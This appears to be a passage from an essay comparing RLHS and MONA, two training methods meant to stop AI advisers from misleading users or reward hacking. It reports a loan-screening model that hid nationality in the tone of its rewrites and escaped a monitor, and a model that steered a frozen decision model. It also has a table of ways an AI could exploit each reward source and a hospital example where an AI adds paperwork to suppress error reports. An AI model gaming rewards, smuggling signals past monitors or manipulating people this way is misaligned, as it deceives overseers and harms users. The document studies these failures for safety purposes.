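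Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 real people. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with a higher score the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
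| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. RLHS approximates realistic value because it scores advice by what a user goes on to do and what happens as a result. But it simulates those users, and simulated users can behave differently from real ones. When Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much better than the real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients' choice of action was either always right or always wrong. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people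 would find difficult, and for naming conditions they didn't predict it at all.

Liang and colleagues can reply that a simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. Their results support this. One of their chatbots still reached an average utility of 0.12 with a smaller, less accurate model as the simulator, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings. This reply works well for shopping, where the user makes one choice from a short list, but poorly for plans with many steps. If simulated nurses completed the 34-step protocol for 95% of doses, the protocol would score 96 and training would favour it, even though the AI had deceived nobody.

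### Training on an overseer's foresight

Google DeepMind researchers take nearly the opposite approach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI learns a series of actions that together earn a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) credits an action $a$ in situation $s$ only with

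$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's own estimate of how useful the action will be later. The AI can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

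The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulated outcome. A frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, and the first model earned approval based on how that decision turned out. The smuggling came back, because the first model learned to write summaries that steered the frozen one. This is the most relevant result for anyone who wants to reward a plan's realistic value by simulating the people who carry it out. The AI may learn to write plans that push the simulated people in directions the overseer hasn't noticed, and real people could respond to the same push.

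AI systems carry out every step in these experiments, so applying MONA to plans that people will carry out is an extension. Whether the overseer's approval approximates intended or realistic value depends on how the overseer forms it. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, roughly from the safest to the least safe. In the first, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves, which is close to intended value. In the second, which they expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues from there. If people continue instead, and the overseer allows for their mistakes, this prediction becomes a forecast of realistic value. The third delegates the prediction to a research team or a prediction market. The other three use simulated or real outcomes and give up more and more of MONA's protection. The last is the same as ordinary reinforcement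 learning.

| Source of the reward | Value it approximates | How an AI could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating straight after the advice | The user's own forecast of realistic value | Raise the user's expectations |
| Simulated users and outcomes (RLHS) | Realistic value for simulated people | Rely on simulated people being more capable than real ones, or steer them |
| Overseer's approval, imagining faithful execution (MONA) | Intended value as the overseer understands it | Propose plans that read well |
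| Overseer's approval, allowing for mistakes (MONA) | The overseer's forecast of realistic value | Make the plan look easier to follow than it is |
| Measured results | Realistic value as measured | Influence the people or the measurements |

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't stop an AI from earning a high reward with a single misleading action, such as telling overseers what they want to hear. RLHS addresses this problem, but they argue that foresight combined with other protections against such actions will be safer than hindsight for future superhuman systems. Their case is strongest for an AI that can find strategies its overseers don't understand, and weaker for a chatbot that recommends televisions, where the main problem is the overseer's foresight. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, partly because it can also prevent an AI from learning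 surprising but good strategies.

Each method would miss a different problem in the hospital example. Suppose the AI adds a step to the checklist requiring nurses to write a two-page report on every error. Nurses then report fewer errors, and the hospital's figures improve. If the hospital rewards the AI for measured results, the AI learns to add more paperwork. An overseer who approves plans in advance would give the step no credit for reducing error reports, because nobody considers that an aim of the checklist. But the same overseer might wrongly believe that nurses will complete 34 steps for 95% of doses.

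The hospital can correct that belief without rewarding the AI for results. It can give its overseers general records of how often nurses complete procedures of different lengths, to use when they approve a plan. It can then try the approved plan on a few wards, have staff from outside those wards count the errors, and use the trial only to decide whether to adopt the plan. This keeps most of MONA's protection as long as the hospital tries few plans. If it tried hundreds and kept the one with the best figures, it would again be selecting for plans that exploit the measurements.
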